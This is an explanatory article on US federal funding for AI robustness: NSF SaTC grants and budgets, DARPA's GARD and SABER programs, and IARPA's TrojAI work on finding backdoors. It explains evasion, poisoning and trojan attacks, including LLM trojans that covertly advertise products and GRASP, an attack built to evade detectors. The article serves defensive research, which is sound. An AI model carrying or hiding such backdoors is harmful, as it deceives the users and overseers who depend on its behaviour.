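# NSF SaTC, DARPA GARD and other US federal funding for AI robustness

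## AI robustness and NSF's SaTC research grants

In security, AI robustness is an AI system's ability to keep working correctly when someone is trying to make it fail. The term also covers coping with accidental problems such as fog or noise, but only an attacker can change tactics in response to a defense. Researchers call the study of such attacks and defenses against them adversarial machine learning.

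Several US agencies have funded research on AI robustness. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university computer science, awards grants through its Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC) program. From about 2019 to 2024, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran GARD, a program on defenses against deceptive inputs. IARPA, DARPA's counterpart in the intelligence agencies, paid teams to look for hidden behavior in AI models through a program called TrojAI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks and houses a federal AI testing center. The agencies differ in whom they pay and how, who chooses the problem, who judges the result, and what remains after the funding ends.

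### Evasion, poisoning and trojans

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model makes a mistake, without changing the model itself. A spammer does this by hand when writing "fr3e m0ney" to get past a mail filter. Against an image classifier, the attacker can calculate which small change to each pixel pushes the model toward the wrong answer, then make all those changes at once. The altered picture, which may look unchanged to a person, is an adversarial example. UC San Diego's *$10M Grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* compares adversarial examples to optical illusions and gives the case of an algorithm that identifies a picture of a rifle as a turtle.

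Poisoning happens earlier, in the training data. Mail filters learn partly from users who click "not spam." A spammer with no direct access to the filter can open thousands of accounts and click that button on his own messages, which teaches the next version of the filter to let them through.

A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behavior in a model that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. For example, a face-recognition system on an office door might admit staff and refuse strangers, but also admit anyone wearing glasses with a certain checkered frame, because someone with access to the training process planted that behavior. Ordinary testing will almost certainly miss this, since none of the test photographs contain the frames. Poisoning is one way to plant a trojan, so the categories overlap.

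### Grants and mission-agency programs

For a grant, NSF publishes a solicitation describing a broad field, and researchers propose the specific problems they want to study. Other researchers review the proposals, and NSF staff decide which to fund. Most of the judging happens before the work begins. Afterwards, the researchers report to NSF and publish their results, which other scientists evaluate.

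A mission agency funds research to meet its own operational needs, as DARPA does for the military. Its staff set the goal and the tests, then pay teams, called performers, to pursue that goal. This concentrates many people on one problem and makes their results comparable, but it depends on the agency choosing the right problem and a test that measures it. A grant program can fund an idea that no official would have thought to request, but it can also leave an urgent problem with no one working on it, and it rarely produces a common way to compare results.

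### The 2018 portfolio and its center

SaTC dates from about 2012. In the program's tenth year, NSF described it as one of the agency's largest research programs, with more than 3,800 awards since it began. It covers cybersecurity and privacy in general, and AI robustness is a small part of that.

NSF showed its interest in AI robustness most clearly in October 2018, when it announced more than 225 new SaTC projects in 32 states, worth a total of $78.2 million. The projects covered topics from cryptography to usability. According to R&D World's *NSF Announces $78.2 Million to Support Frontiers of Cybersecurity, Privacy Research* (2018), the most prominent award was $10 million over five years for a Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning. Patrick McDaniel of Penn State led the center, with partners at Stanford, Berkeley, UC San Diego, Virginia and Wisconsin–Madison.

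The center had three lines of work. The first was defending trained models against adversarial inputs, which is the evasion problem. The second was finding rigorous ways to measure how robust a model and its training data are. According to UC San Diego, this part of the plan included training methods that an attacker cannot manipulate, which bears on poisoning. The third, four years before ChatGPT, was studying how people might abuse generative models, which produce text or images, for instance to make fake content, and how to prevent that abuse. McDaniel wanted algorithms with "rigorous and meaningful guarantees" and saw an opportunity to develop them before critical systems came to depend on machine learning.

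Kamalika Chaudhuri, who led the San Diego part of the center, had studied with colleagues why adversarial examples exist, using nearest neighbor classifiers, which label a new item by looking up the most similar items in their training data. The researchers showed that more training data would make certain classifiers of this kind more robust. Part of the vulnerability therefore came from a shortage of data, not from an unfixable flaw in the method. The result does not automatically apply to the image recognizers that had made adversarial examples famous, because those were deep neural networks, which do not work by looking up neighbors. The paper was already out when the university announced the $10 million grant, so it shows what the team brought to the center more than what the grant paid for.

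Neither NSF's announcement nor the university's named a test that the center's defenses would have to pass, which is normal for a grant. The center's record therefore consists of papers and trained people, with no measure of how much harder its work made attacks. Some of the training extended well beyond graduate students. Participating researchers were already running a summer school for under-represented groups and webinars for high school students.

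### The current rules

In December 2024, NSF posted a rewritten call, *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)* (NSF 25-515). NSF anticipates about $60 million a year in funding and about 75 awards, 60 of them for research and 15 for education. Researchers can request up to $1.2 million per project for up to four years. A successor on the scale of the 2018 Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning would need more than eight times that amount, so it would need funding from another program.

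Only US universities, colleges and non-profit research organizations can apply for SaTC grants. A person whose main job is at a for-profit company cannot lead a project or serve as senior staff on one. This constrains AI security research, because companies build the most capable models and know the most about how they work.

Within the program's limits, SaTC applicants have wide freedom to choose their subject. NSF lists five broad topics but tells applicants not to feel bound by them. One is "cybersecurity and artificial intelligence," and its examples include adversarial machine learning, criminals' use of AI, AI tools for detecting attacks, and privacy-preserving machine learning. NSF picks the subject itself only for "seedling" projects of up to $300,000, which address special topics that the agency announces by letter.

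Some of SaTC's rules suit the study of AI robustness well. Every research proposal has to describe a specific risk, malicious intent or threat. Reliability work that doesn't involve an attacker belongs in other NSF programs. NSF also prefers research that yields general principles and holds up against "strong, adaptive attackers" over fixes for a single system. An adaptive attacker uses knowledge of a defense to design an attack against it. This is the most important test in the field because a defense can stop every known attack and still fail against a new one designed to beat it.

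SaTC also excludes projects that focus primarily on offensive techniques, especially where the work could harm existing infrastructure. This rule is an awkward fit for adversarial machine learning, where researchers attack a defense to find out whether it works. The word "primarily" seems to permit such attacks, and the topic list mentions attacks on AI systems. Researchers who want to break other people's defenses and publish the results would probably have to present their proposal as a study of defense.

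NSF also removed the Transition to Practice category, which was meant to move research results into use. Applicants with that aim, such as those who want to turn a defense into software that a hospital or bank can run, now have to look to another part of NSF, the Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships. SaTC instead offers an optional supplement of up to $50,000, within the project's budget, for turning research into teaching material.

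The drop from 225 projects in 2018 to 75 in the current estimate does not necessarily mean that SaTC has lost two-thirds of its projects, because the two counts may not measure the same thing. The 2018 portfolio averages about $350,000 a project, or $300,000 without the center, while the current estimate averages $800,000 an award. NSF often makes a separate award to each university in a joint project, which can inflate a count. The 2018 total also includes an award that runs over five years, whereas the current $60 million is a yearly forecast that depends on available funds. NSF's figures are hard to reconcile even within a single announcement, in which it reported about 200 research awards for SaTC's tenth year but a lifetime total that averages 380 awards a year.

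### What share goes to AI robustness

NSF's 2018 and tenth-year announcements give totals for the whole program but no separate figure for AI robustness, and the current solicitation sets no money aside for it. In 2018, the center alone accounted for about an eighth of the program's $78.2 million, which is a minimum for AI robustness that year, since some of the other projects presumably touched on the subject too. That minimum does not apply to other years. The large awards NSF announced in the tenth year went to the security of open-source software, the privacy of vulnerable groups, and hardware that protects data during processing.

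Outsiders would find it difficult to count NSF's grants for AI robustness because the work is spread across topics and programs. A mathematician who proves that no small change to an image can alter a classifier's answer might apply to SaTC under "foundations," and an economist who studies attackers' incentives might apply under "human aspects." Other researchers apply to NSF's general computer science programs, so their grants don't appear in SaTC. The new solicitation requires keywords on research proposals, which NSF could use to make such a count.

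Government-wide figures are even less detailed. The National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, reports each year on computing research across the federal agencies. NSTC's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) puts the President's request for fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026) at $7.8 billion, of which $2.8 billion is for AI. The AI category includes "AI security and resilience" alongside basic methods, human-AI collaboration, datasets and standards. Cybersecurity and privacy form a separate category. A project on adversarial examples could reasonably go in either category, and in both its funding would be part of a much larger sum and not listed separately.

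Twelve departments and agencies report spending under the AI total, with DARPA and NIST counted under their parent departments. IARPA is not among them, although it belongs to the wider computing program, so the $2.8 billion probably also leaves out work like TrojAI. The whole figure is a request that the White House sent to Congress in May 2025.

NSF planned to spend $965 million on AI in fiscal 2025, across all its directorates and with some overlap between topics, according to its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). SaTC's entire $60 million would be about 6 percent of that, and most of SaTC has nothing to do with AI robustness.

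### Fewer new grants from a flat budget

SaTC is still open. NSF's (2024) listing on the federal grants site, last updated on October 5, 2026, gives January 25, 2027 as the next target date and still shows $60 million. But in July 2025 NSF stopped accepting SaTC education proposals, which accounted for about 15 of the 75 awards in the solicitation. It pointed applicants to other programs, including one that funds scholarships in AI and cybersecurity.

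The pause came in 2025, the same year NSF terminated more than 1,600 research grants, nearly half of them on science and engineering education, according to FYI, the American Institute of Physics' policy news service. That count covers the whole agency and does not show how many were SaTC projects.

New awards have fallen as well. Ross (2026), in *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations*, calculated from grant records that NSF made about 8,650 awards in 2025, the fewest since 1985. In June 2026, Ross thought the year's pace looked most like that of 1973, when NSF made about 1,700 awards. The agency then sped up and had issued 5,684 new grants by August 19. Internal data suggested the total would reach about 6,100 by the end of September, 46 percent below the average for 2021 to 2024. These later figures come from 文 (2026), in *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*, a Chinese-language summary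 of reporting by the journal *Nature*.

This coverage does not include a separate count for SaTC. The closest available figure is for the computer science directorate, CISE, whose staff lead the program. CISE had made 474 new grants by the same August date, compared with an average of 838 by that point in fiscal years 2021 through 2024, a drop of 43 percent. These figures come from a company blog post, Granted's *NSF's Biggest AI Funding Door Closes September 10* (2026), but the drop fits the pattern across the agency. If SaTC shrank at the same rate as CISE, it made a little over half its usual number of new awards, though its actual decline may have been larger or smaller.

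Congress kept NSF's budget almost flat for fiscal 2026, enacting $8.75 billion after the White House requested $3.9 billion. The decline in new grants instead has two main explanations, both involving how the executive branch handled the money. One is that the White House has withheld $1 billion of NSF's budget for a project called Grand Research Challenges, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*. The project is meant to support fields that include AI, so some of the money may still reach AI researchers.

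The other explanation is a change in how NSF pays for grants. NSF used to pay many of them in yearly installments, but staff members say, according to 文's summary, that they can no longer do this in most cases. An analysis by Grant Witness, a non-profit that tracks changes in US research funding, found that NSF now pays new grants in full at the start while also paying off the balance of old ones. A four-year SaTC project at the $1.2 million limit would use $300,000 of this year's budget if paid in equal installments, but the full $1.2 million if paid up front. NSF can therefore start far fewer projects with the same budget, although each one is safer from a later cut. This is why Republicans on the House Science Committee could argue in June that NSF's total funding was "very commensurate" with earlier years while the number of grants was collapsing. That defense looked weaker by September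 21, when NSF was more than a billion dollars behind on grants with nine days left in the fiscal year, according to Quinn (2026), in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*.

The White House has again asked for deep cuts for fiscal 2027. The table's 2025 column shows money that NSF had and planned to spend, while the 2027 column is only a proposal. The rows overlap, so some money is counted in more than one row.

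| | FY2025 plan | FY2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, discretionary total | $8,826 million | $3,963 million | −55% |
| Computer science directorate (CISE) | $933 million | $346 million | −63% |
| AI, across all of NSF | $965 million | $655 million | −32% |
| Computing and networking research, across all of NSF | $1,962 million | $821 million | −58% |

SaTC has no line in the request's main summary tables or on the CISE page. It appears in the list of acronyms under "NSF-wide investments," but the table of contents has no entry for it in the chapter on those investments. AI would lose less funding than most fields, and NSF lists the robustness of AI-based decision-making and the interplay of AI and cybersecurity among the subjects it plans to support. Competition for the remaining money would be severe, as NSF estimates that it would fund 7 percent of research proposals, down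 from 18 percent. NSF would also close its directorate for social and behavioral sciences, one of the four behind SaTC 2.0.

Congress decides whether any of this happens, and it has recently favored NSF. FABBS's *President's FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026) points out that Congress largely rejected the similar request for fiscal 2026. The House Science Committee questioned the President's science adviser about the new request in July 2026, but the appropriations committees write the spending bills. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, Widder (2026) argues that those committees "never stopped defending" the agency even as its standing in the executive branch collapsed, and he addresses three of his proposals to them for December. A good appropriation would not be enough to restore SaTC, though. NSF's budget was nearly flat in fiscal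 2026, yet the August projection showed it making its fewest new grants in more than forty years.

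## DARPA's GARD program and its defenses against deceptive inputs

DARPA started Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in 2019 because published defenses kept failing against attacks slightly different from the ones they were built to stop. DARPA's launch statement, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), gave the example of a visually altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. DARPA wanted defenses that would hold against the many attacks possible in a given situation. Hava Siegelmann, GARD's first manager, said, "We must ensure ML is safe and incapable of being deceived."

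One of the most promising defenses at the time was adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while training it and teach it the right answers to the altered inputs. DARPA acknowledged in its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), that this works against any attack that keeps its changes below a fixed size. But training was slow, and the protection applied to only one way of measuring size. A model that withstands tiny changes to every pixel can still fail when someone adds a sticker, which changes a few pixels by a lot.

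Attackers were also starting to use these methods outside the laboratory. Bruce Draper, who took over from Siegelmann shortly before the work began, described an early case in the Open Source Initiative's 2023 podcast *How to secure AI systems*. He said that in 2017 malware writers worked out how to fool a company's AI-based malware detector and then attacked the company's customers.

### Teams and cost

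DARPA divided GARD into theory, defenses and evaluation. The theory teams would study what makes models vulnerable and how well a defense can do with limited resources. The defense teams would build algorithms for still images and for audio, video or both. A single evaluation team would build the software to test those algorithms. DARPA barred organizations it picked for theory or defenses from joining the evaluation team, so that no one would evaluate their own work.

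DARPA planned GARD as a 48-month program with three phases of increasing difficulty. Models would first use a single camera or microphone, then several sensors of the same kind, then combinations such as audio and video. DARPA ruled out many subjects, including data theft, random noise, ordinary cybersecurity, attacks on military systems, and methods that only detect an attack.

DARPA could pay teams through contracts, grants, cooperative agreements or more flexible deals called "other transactions." Companies could lead projects, which SaTC does not allow. Intel was the prime contractor for a four-year project with Georgia Tech on object detection, the task of finding and labeling the objects in a scene. The team looked for coherence across space, time and meaning, since a real car, for example, does not turn into a bird for a single frame of video.

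The University of Maryland received $3.1 million over four years, according to UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*. Tom Goldstein's team there planned to work on evasion and poisoning attacks, and to prove mathematically that certain attacks could not succeed. Its subjects included copyright detectors and stock-trading bots, which Goldstein believed no one had studied for vulnerability to such attacks.

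Draper said the program had about 15 partners. Universities did most of the work, especially on algorithms, while companies such as IBM and Two Six Technologies and the non-profit MITRE did most of the testing work.

DARPA's call for proposals did not give a total budget. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, when the program would be over, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Fifteen awards of Maryland's size would total about $46 million, but this is only a rough guide to the program's scale because the awards probably varied and some partners shared an award.

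### How GARD planned to score a defense

Each evaluation starts with a scenario in which a government evaluator sets the model's task, what the attacker can change, how much the attacker knows, and how much computing power each side has. For example, the model might have to read street signs in photographs while the attacker can put one sticker on each sign. The attacker might know almost nothing about the model, be able to send it pictures and see its answers, or have a full copy of it. DARPA wanted at least one scenario per phase to be in the physical world. It promised teams ample notice of the scenarios, whereas IARPA's TrojAI tests submissions on hidden data.

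The evaluators then run the attack on three versions of the model: one with no defense, one with a standard defense, and one with the new GARD defense. Suppose the undefended model reads 90 percent of signs correctly without an attack and 10 percent under attack. The standard defense might raise accuracy under attack to 30 percent, and the GARD defense to 50 percent.

DARPA's first score is the share of lost accuracy that the new defense recovers. The attack lowered accuracy by 80 percentage points and the new defense recovered 40, for a score of 0.5. The second score is the number of points the new defense recovers divided by the number the standard defense recovers. The standard defense recovered 20 points, so the new one scores 2.

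For images, DARPA wanted scores above 0.3 and 1.3 in the first phase, 0.7 and 2 in the second, and 0.95 and 3 in the third. The defense in the example would pass the first phase and fail the second. For sound and video, the target for the second score rose to 10 and then to 100. In the example, even a defense that restored all the lost accuracy would get a second score of only 4. A second score of 100 is possible only if the standard defense recovers 1 percent or less of the lost accuracy, so DARPA presumably expected existing defenses for sound and video to be nearly useless.

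Both scores depend on the strength of the attack, since almost any defense looks good against a weak one. A serious test therefore needs an adaptive attack, meaning one designed to get around the specific defense. For example, if a defense blurs every picture to weaken the sticker's pattern, a sticker that fooled the original model may fail, but an attacker who knows about the blur can search for a pattern that still works after blurring.

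DARPA let GARD's evaluators use only published attacks, which they could adjust to fit a scenario, and told the other teams not to invent new ones. The evaluators would add new attacks as other researchers published them, and in the last phase the attacker would have full knowledge of the model. These rules made the tests easier to repeat but left little room for attacks designed to beat a particular GARD defense.

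### The public tools

In December 2021, DARPA announced that GARD researchers had released their testing tools to the public (DARPA, 2021). The main one is Armory, a testbed that runs a defended model through a scenario and measures the result. Other researchers can repeat the test or change the scenario to see whether the defense still works. Draper said it was meant for people who test AI systems, including systems their organization bought.

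Armory gets many of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of attacks and defenses for developers. ART was an existing open-source library from IBM that GARD "made better," as Draper put it in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*. The program added datasets and methods for evaluation. ART also covers attacks that GARD's research left out, such as extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it.

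APRICOT is a dataset for studying physical patches, such as printed stickers, that fool object detectors. Physical attacks are hard to compare because lighting, distance and camera angle vary between experiments. A shared dataset lets laboratories test their defenses on the same material. MITRE also supplied datasets and scenarios for Armory.

Google Research contributed a set of exercises built around defenses it knew were broken. Each defense represents a common idea, and the reader has to evaluate it properly and find the flaw. The exercises address the problem that led to GARD. DARPA noted in its announcement that researchers often believed a defense worked against a wide range of attacks, then found that it failed when an attack changed slightly. DARPA also credits the University of Chicago with a share of this work but doesn't say which part.

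### A defense with a proof

A certified defense comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's answer. Levine and Feizi developed one, with some support from GARD, in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020). In a patch attack, the attacker can change the pixels inside a small square in any way but cannot change the rest of the picture.

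A new attack had recently cut the accuracy of the leading practical defense against patches to 14 percent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The researchers who broke that defense, including Goldstein, also published the first certified defense against patches, but they doubted that it would scale to ImageNet.

Levine and Feizi's model predicts what a picture shows from a narrow vertical band, with everything else blanked out. It repeats this with a band starting at every column, and a band that runs off one edge continues from the other. The most common prediction becomes the final answer. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, are 32 pixels wide, so the model makes 32 predictions for each picture.

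A patch can affect only the votes from bands that touch it. If the patch is m pixels wide and each band is s pixels wide, a band touches the patch when it starts on one of the patch's m columns or on one of the s − 1 columns just to the left, so m + s − 1 bands touch it. At worst, the attacker moves all those votes from the leading answer to the runner-up. Each moved vote shrinks the lead by two, so the answer is safe if its lead is more than 2(m + s − 1).

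For a patch 5 pixels wide and bands 4 pixels wide, the attacker can affect 8 votes, so the lead has to be more than 16 to guarantee the right answer. If the vote is 25 to 7, the lead is 18, and the worst possible attack leaves the right answer ahead by 17 to 15. If the vote is 22 to 10, the attack could reverse the result to 14 to 18, so the proof offers no guarantee, although a patch that moves all eight votes may not exist. A lead of exactly 16 can end in a tie, which the model breaks using a fixed order of labels.

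The full version also lets the model abstain on a band that shows too little, or vote for several answers at once. The proof still holds, because the patch can change each answer's vote total by at most 8.

"De-randomized" in the title refers to an earlier method that kept randomly chosen pixels instead of a band. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, that method worked best with 45 of the 784 pixels, which allows about 4 × 10<sup>73</sup> possible selections. No computer can check them all, so the researchers had to sample them and accept a small chance of error. With only one band per column, the model can check every band, and the guarantee is exact.

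The table gives the 2020 results. Clean accuracy is the share of pictures the model classifies correctly when no one is attacking it. Certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly and for which the proof also rules out a successful patch attack.

| Test set and patch size | Levine and Feizi, certified (clean) | Earlier certified defense, certified (clean) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5×5 pixels | 52.4% (96.5%) | 60.4% (92.0%) |
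| CIFAR-10, 5×5 pixels | 57.6% (83.8%) | 30.3% (47.8%) |
| ImageNet, 42×42 pixels | 13.9% (44.6%) | No result |

The ImageNet figure is about the same as the 14 percent that the broken defense scored under attack. But a better attack could lower the broken defense's score further, while no patch of the stated size can push Levine and Feizi's model below 13.9 percent on the same pictures. This guarantee came with a large loss of accuracy. With no attack, the model got more than half of the ImageNet photographs wrong, while the broken defense got 71 percent right.

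Levine and Feizi also tried an adaptive attack on their own model. Attackers usually calculate how each small change to a pixel affects a model's confidence, but a yes-or-no vote doesn't change gradually, so the researchers aimed the attack at a stand-in model that output its confidence in each answer. The guarantee held, as they had proved it would, and their model did much better than an undefended one.

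The proof covers a single square patch up to a chosen size. A sticker on a road sign takes up more pixels as a car approaches, so it can outgrow that limit. The proof also doesn't cover small changes to the whole picture, because these affect every band at once. In a test with such changes, the defended model was less accurate than an ordinary one. The defended model can also give the same wrong answer with or without a patch.

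Later researchers reduced some of these drawbacks by combining the voting method with vision transformers, a newer type of neural network. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) reports that this combination gave stronger guarantees with less computation and little loss of ordinary accuracy. The restrictions on the attacker were harder to remove. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) criticizes the original voting method's guarantees for relying on assumptions about patch size and placement that often fail in practice. In medical scans, for instance, the disturbed areas may be irregular or spread over several parts of the picture.

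### One paper with several funders

The acknowledgements in Levine and Feizi's paper list an NSF CAREER award, a NIST grant and the number of DARPA's GARD announcement, so both NSF and GARD money supported the work. CAREER awards support early-career faculty in many fields, and the acknowledgements do not show whether this one came through SaTC.

The result is therefore hard to credit to any one agency. The paper first appeared in February 2020, about two months after the start date that DARPA told applicants to assume, so some of the work was probably done before GARD funding began. Feizi worked at Maryland but is not among the researchers that UMIACS names on Goldstein's project, which suggests that the university had more than one source of GARD funding.

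### What GARD left behind

GARD's clearest success was in evaluation, where it left working tools that anyone can use. Draper told the Open Source Initiative that IBM would continue to develop ART and Two Six would maintain Armory once the funding ended in 2024. He hoped that a community of volunteers and companies would form around the tools, so that when a new attack appeared, someone would write a defense that everyone using ART could download. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which promotes the use of AI across the military, also received some of GARD's tools and could adapt them to military needs.

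The theory made less progress. In 2023, Draper said that practice was still ahead of theory and that there was "still a long way to go." He compared the field with encryption, where engineers can relate key length to security, something no one could do for a defended AI model.

The defenses themselves are harder to judge. Matt Turek, a deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said in March 2024 that the program had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physical attacks. But DARPA's program summary, *GARD*, lists the public tools without scores against the 2019 targets, so it does not show whether any defense recovered 95 percent of lost accuracy. Draper, who had earlier described the goal as a system that no one could deceive, now expected attackers and defenders to keep responding to each other, and hoped to give developers the best defenses available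 at any given time.

### From defenses to military red teams

In March 2025, DARPA invited proposals for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). The program pays for red teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. The targets are AI-enabled battlefield systems, including autonomous ground and air vehicles, according to DARPA's *HR001125S0009 SABER*. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025) lists poisoned training data, physical patches and model theft among the threats.

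SABER takes on several problems that GARD avoided. GARD was basic research that used general datasets and excluded attacks on military systems. This helps explain why the Pentagon still needed a way to assess its deployed AI after receiving GARD's tools. GARD also left out ordinary cybersecurity, whereas a SABER team can tamper with the computer on which a model runs. But SABER covers models that classify or detect things and excludes large language models, as DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms.

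In explaining the need for SABER, DARPA also noted that researchers had mostly demonstrated these attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. An enemy would rarely have those advantages, so the laboratory results may not show how well the attacks would work in a military operation.

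## IARPA's TrojAI program and the search for hidden backdoors

An intelligence agency may receive a finished AI model from a contractor or a public website. It then has the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, but not the data used to train it. Someone may have planted a trojan, or hidden backdoor, in the model before the agency received it. In an example from IARPA's *TrojAI*, a model that is supposed to tell soldiers from civilians treats anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

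Securing the training data would prevent some of these attacks, but IARPA considered that impractical. Developers train on vast public datasets and often build on models that strangers have published. IARPA therefore wanted software that could inspect a finished model and estimate the probability that it contained a trojan.

### Teams and rounds

IARPA presented TrojAI to potential applicants in February 2019, called for proposals that May and started the work in 2020. In 2022 it extended the program to cover more kinds of AI and to look for ways to remove trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the program's final report, describes this history. Kristopher Reese managed TrojAI.

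Four organizations under contract led the performer teams: the chip designer Arm, the defense contractor Peraton, and the nonprofit institutes SRI International and the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI). Many of the researchers came from universities, including Purdue, Indiana, Boston University, Stony Brook and UC San Diego. NIST ran the tests, and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories helped with evaluation. IARPA's program page lists the lead organizations but not what they were paid.

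The program ran in competitive rounds, each on one kind of AI. In the first, in June 2020, the models classified traffic signs, and the usual trigger was a colored polygon stuck on the sign. Later rounds covered text classifiers, object detectors, malware detectors and agents that navigate simple worlds. Large language models came last, because the program could not work on them until Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023. The final datasets date from late 2024.

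The test teams also varied the triggers. Some were photo filters that changed the color of a whole picture. One object detector missed a zebra with a patch on it but found the other zebras in the scene. A navigation agent that normally avoided lava would walk into it after seeing lava squares arranged in a cross. Some language models answered a question correctly, then advertised a made-up product.

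### Hidden tests at NIST

The test teams built 19,264 models for the rounds, about half of them with trojans. For each round they published a training set that identified the clean models. NIST withheld the test set and, for most rounds, an additional holdout set.

*Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) described how the testing worked. A team packed its detector and all the software it needed into a single file, called a container, and sent it to NIST. NIST ran the detector on the hidden models in an isolated virtual machine with no internet connection. For each model, the detector had to return the probability that the model contained a trojan. NIST posted the team's score on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, and outside researchers could also enter.

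This method is called sequestered evaluation. If NIST had handed over the test models, researchers could have worked out some of the answers by examining each one by hand. IARPA wanted an automatic tool that worked without its inventors' help. Hiding the models also made it harder to tailor a detector to them, although a team could still learn something from its scores by submitting many times. NIST used the holdout set to check for this.

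The leaderboard first ranked teams by cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid the penalty, even when their detectors already separated clean models from trojaned ones fairly well. The program eventually switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random trojaned model a higher score than a random clean one. A ROC-AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

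### Looking for anomalies in the weights

Weight analysis searches a model's parameters for statistical anomalies without running the model. For each layer, a detector might calculate the largest weight, the average and the spread. It then learns from labeled examples which combinations of these numbers tend to accompany a trojan.

Researchers at UC San Diego used a simpler version for triggers that work on any input. The last layer of an image classifier has a row of weights for each possible answer. If a trigger makes the classifier label every picture a "speed limit sign," a much wider range of internal signals has to lead to that answer than to the others, and the weights in its row tend to add up to a larger number. The researchers used a standard statistical test to look for one row with an unusually large sum.

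Weight analysis is fast and worked very well on small models. ICSI's detector scored 0.99 on a set of PDF malware detectors and took about ten minutes to check the whole set. But larger models have more spare capacity, so an attacker can spread a trojan across many tiny weight changes that look like ordinary variation.

Comparing models weight by weight can also be misleading, because two models can behave identically while storing the same neurons in a different order. One solution is to sort the weights by size before comparing them. On models trained from scratch to read handwritten digits, this raised a detector's score from 0.54 to 0.87. But on one group of traffic-sign models that developers had adapted from existing ones, sorting lowered the score from 1.0 to 0.8, probably because those models still shared a common neuron order and sorting removed that information.

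Weight analysis also needs a collection of similar models known to be clean or trojaned, which a buyer may not have. A high score is only grounds for suspicion, because the detector can't identify the trigger.

### Working backward to the trigger

Trigger inversion looks for the smallest change to an input that forces the model to give a chosen answer. For pictures, a common form of the search is:

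minimize over M and P:  Σ L( f( (1 − M) · x + M · P ), t ) + λ · ‖M‖

Here x is a clean picture, and Σ adds up the results over several such pictures. M is a mask that gives each pixel a number from 0 (keep it) to 1 (replace it), and P contains the replacement colors, so (1 − M) · x + M · P is the original picture with a possible trigger pasted on. The model is f, t is the answer the attacker may want, and L measures how far the model is from giving that answer. ‖M‖ is the sum of the mask's numbers, which represents the size of the trigger, and λ sets how heavily to penalize that size.

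The detector starts with a random mask and pattern and adjusts them step by step to lower the total. It repeats the search for each possible answer. A large enough change can force almost any answer, so finding a change that works is little evidence of a trojan. But if most answers require repainting half the sign, while "speed limit" requires only a patch the size of a sticky note, the model probably has a trojan, and the patch is a rough copy of its trigger.

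These searches can be slow. A Purdue method called K-Arm cut scanning time by 62 to 99 percent by concentrating on the answers whose triggers were shrinking fastest. Object detectors were even harder to scan because they make many predictions about each picture. Existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model in a round where NIST allowed 10 minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN reduced this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising predictions early.

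Text posed another problem because a word cannot change by a tiny amount as a pixel can. PICCOLO, also from the Purdue group, replaced the unknown trigger word with a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The search could adjust those probabilities smoothly and then pick out the most likely words. PICCOLO scored around 0.9 in tests that included 3,839 models from three rounds.

The ROC-AUC scores below come from rounds in which Reese and colleagues give results for both approaches.

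| Models in the round | Weight analysis (ICSI) | Trigger inversion (best team) |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Navigation agents, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Navigation agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Trigger inversion had a clear advantage on object detectors, the most complex models in the table. Its perfect scores on navigation agents are weaker evidence for the method, because SRI's detector measured how strongly small changes in an agent's view affected its decisions and did not reconstruct a trigger.

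Trigger inversion works best when the trigger is small and consistent. It works less well on photo filters, which change every pixel, although some teams developed versions that could handle them. Attackers can also design backdoors to resist it. TrojAI researchers created an attack called GRASP that makes a model's output change more gradually around the trigger, and it evaded detectors that follow steep changes.

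### Language models and less reliable trojans

A detector can't try every phrase that might be a trigger for a language model, because there are far too many. BAIT, another detector from the Purdue group, looks for the attacker's intended response instead. If training has taught a model to produce a fixed sentence, the first word of that sentence makes the next word very likely, and so on to the end. BAIT tries each entry in the model's vocabulary as the first word of a response to a set of ordinary prompts. It reports a trojan if the model produces the same continuation with unusual certainty.

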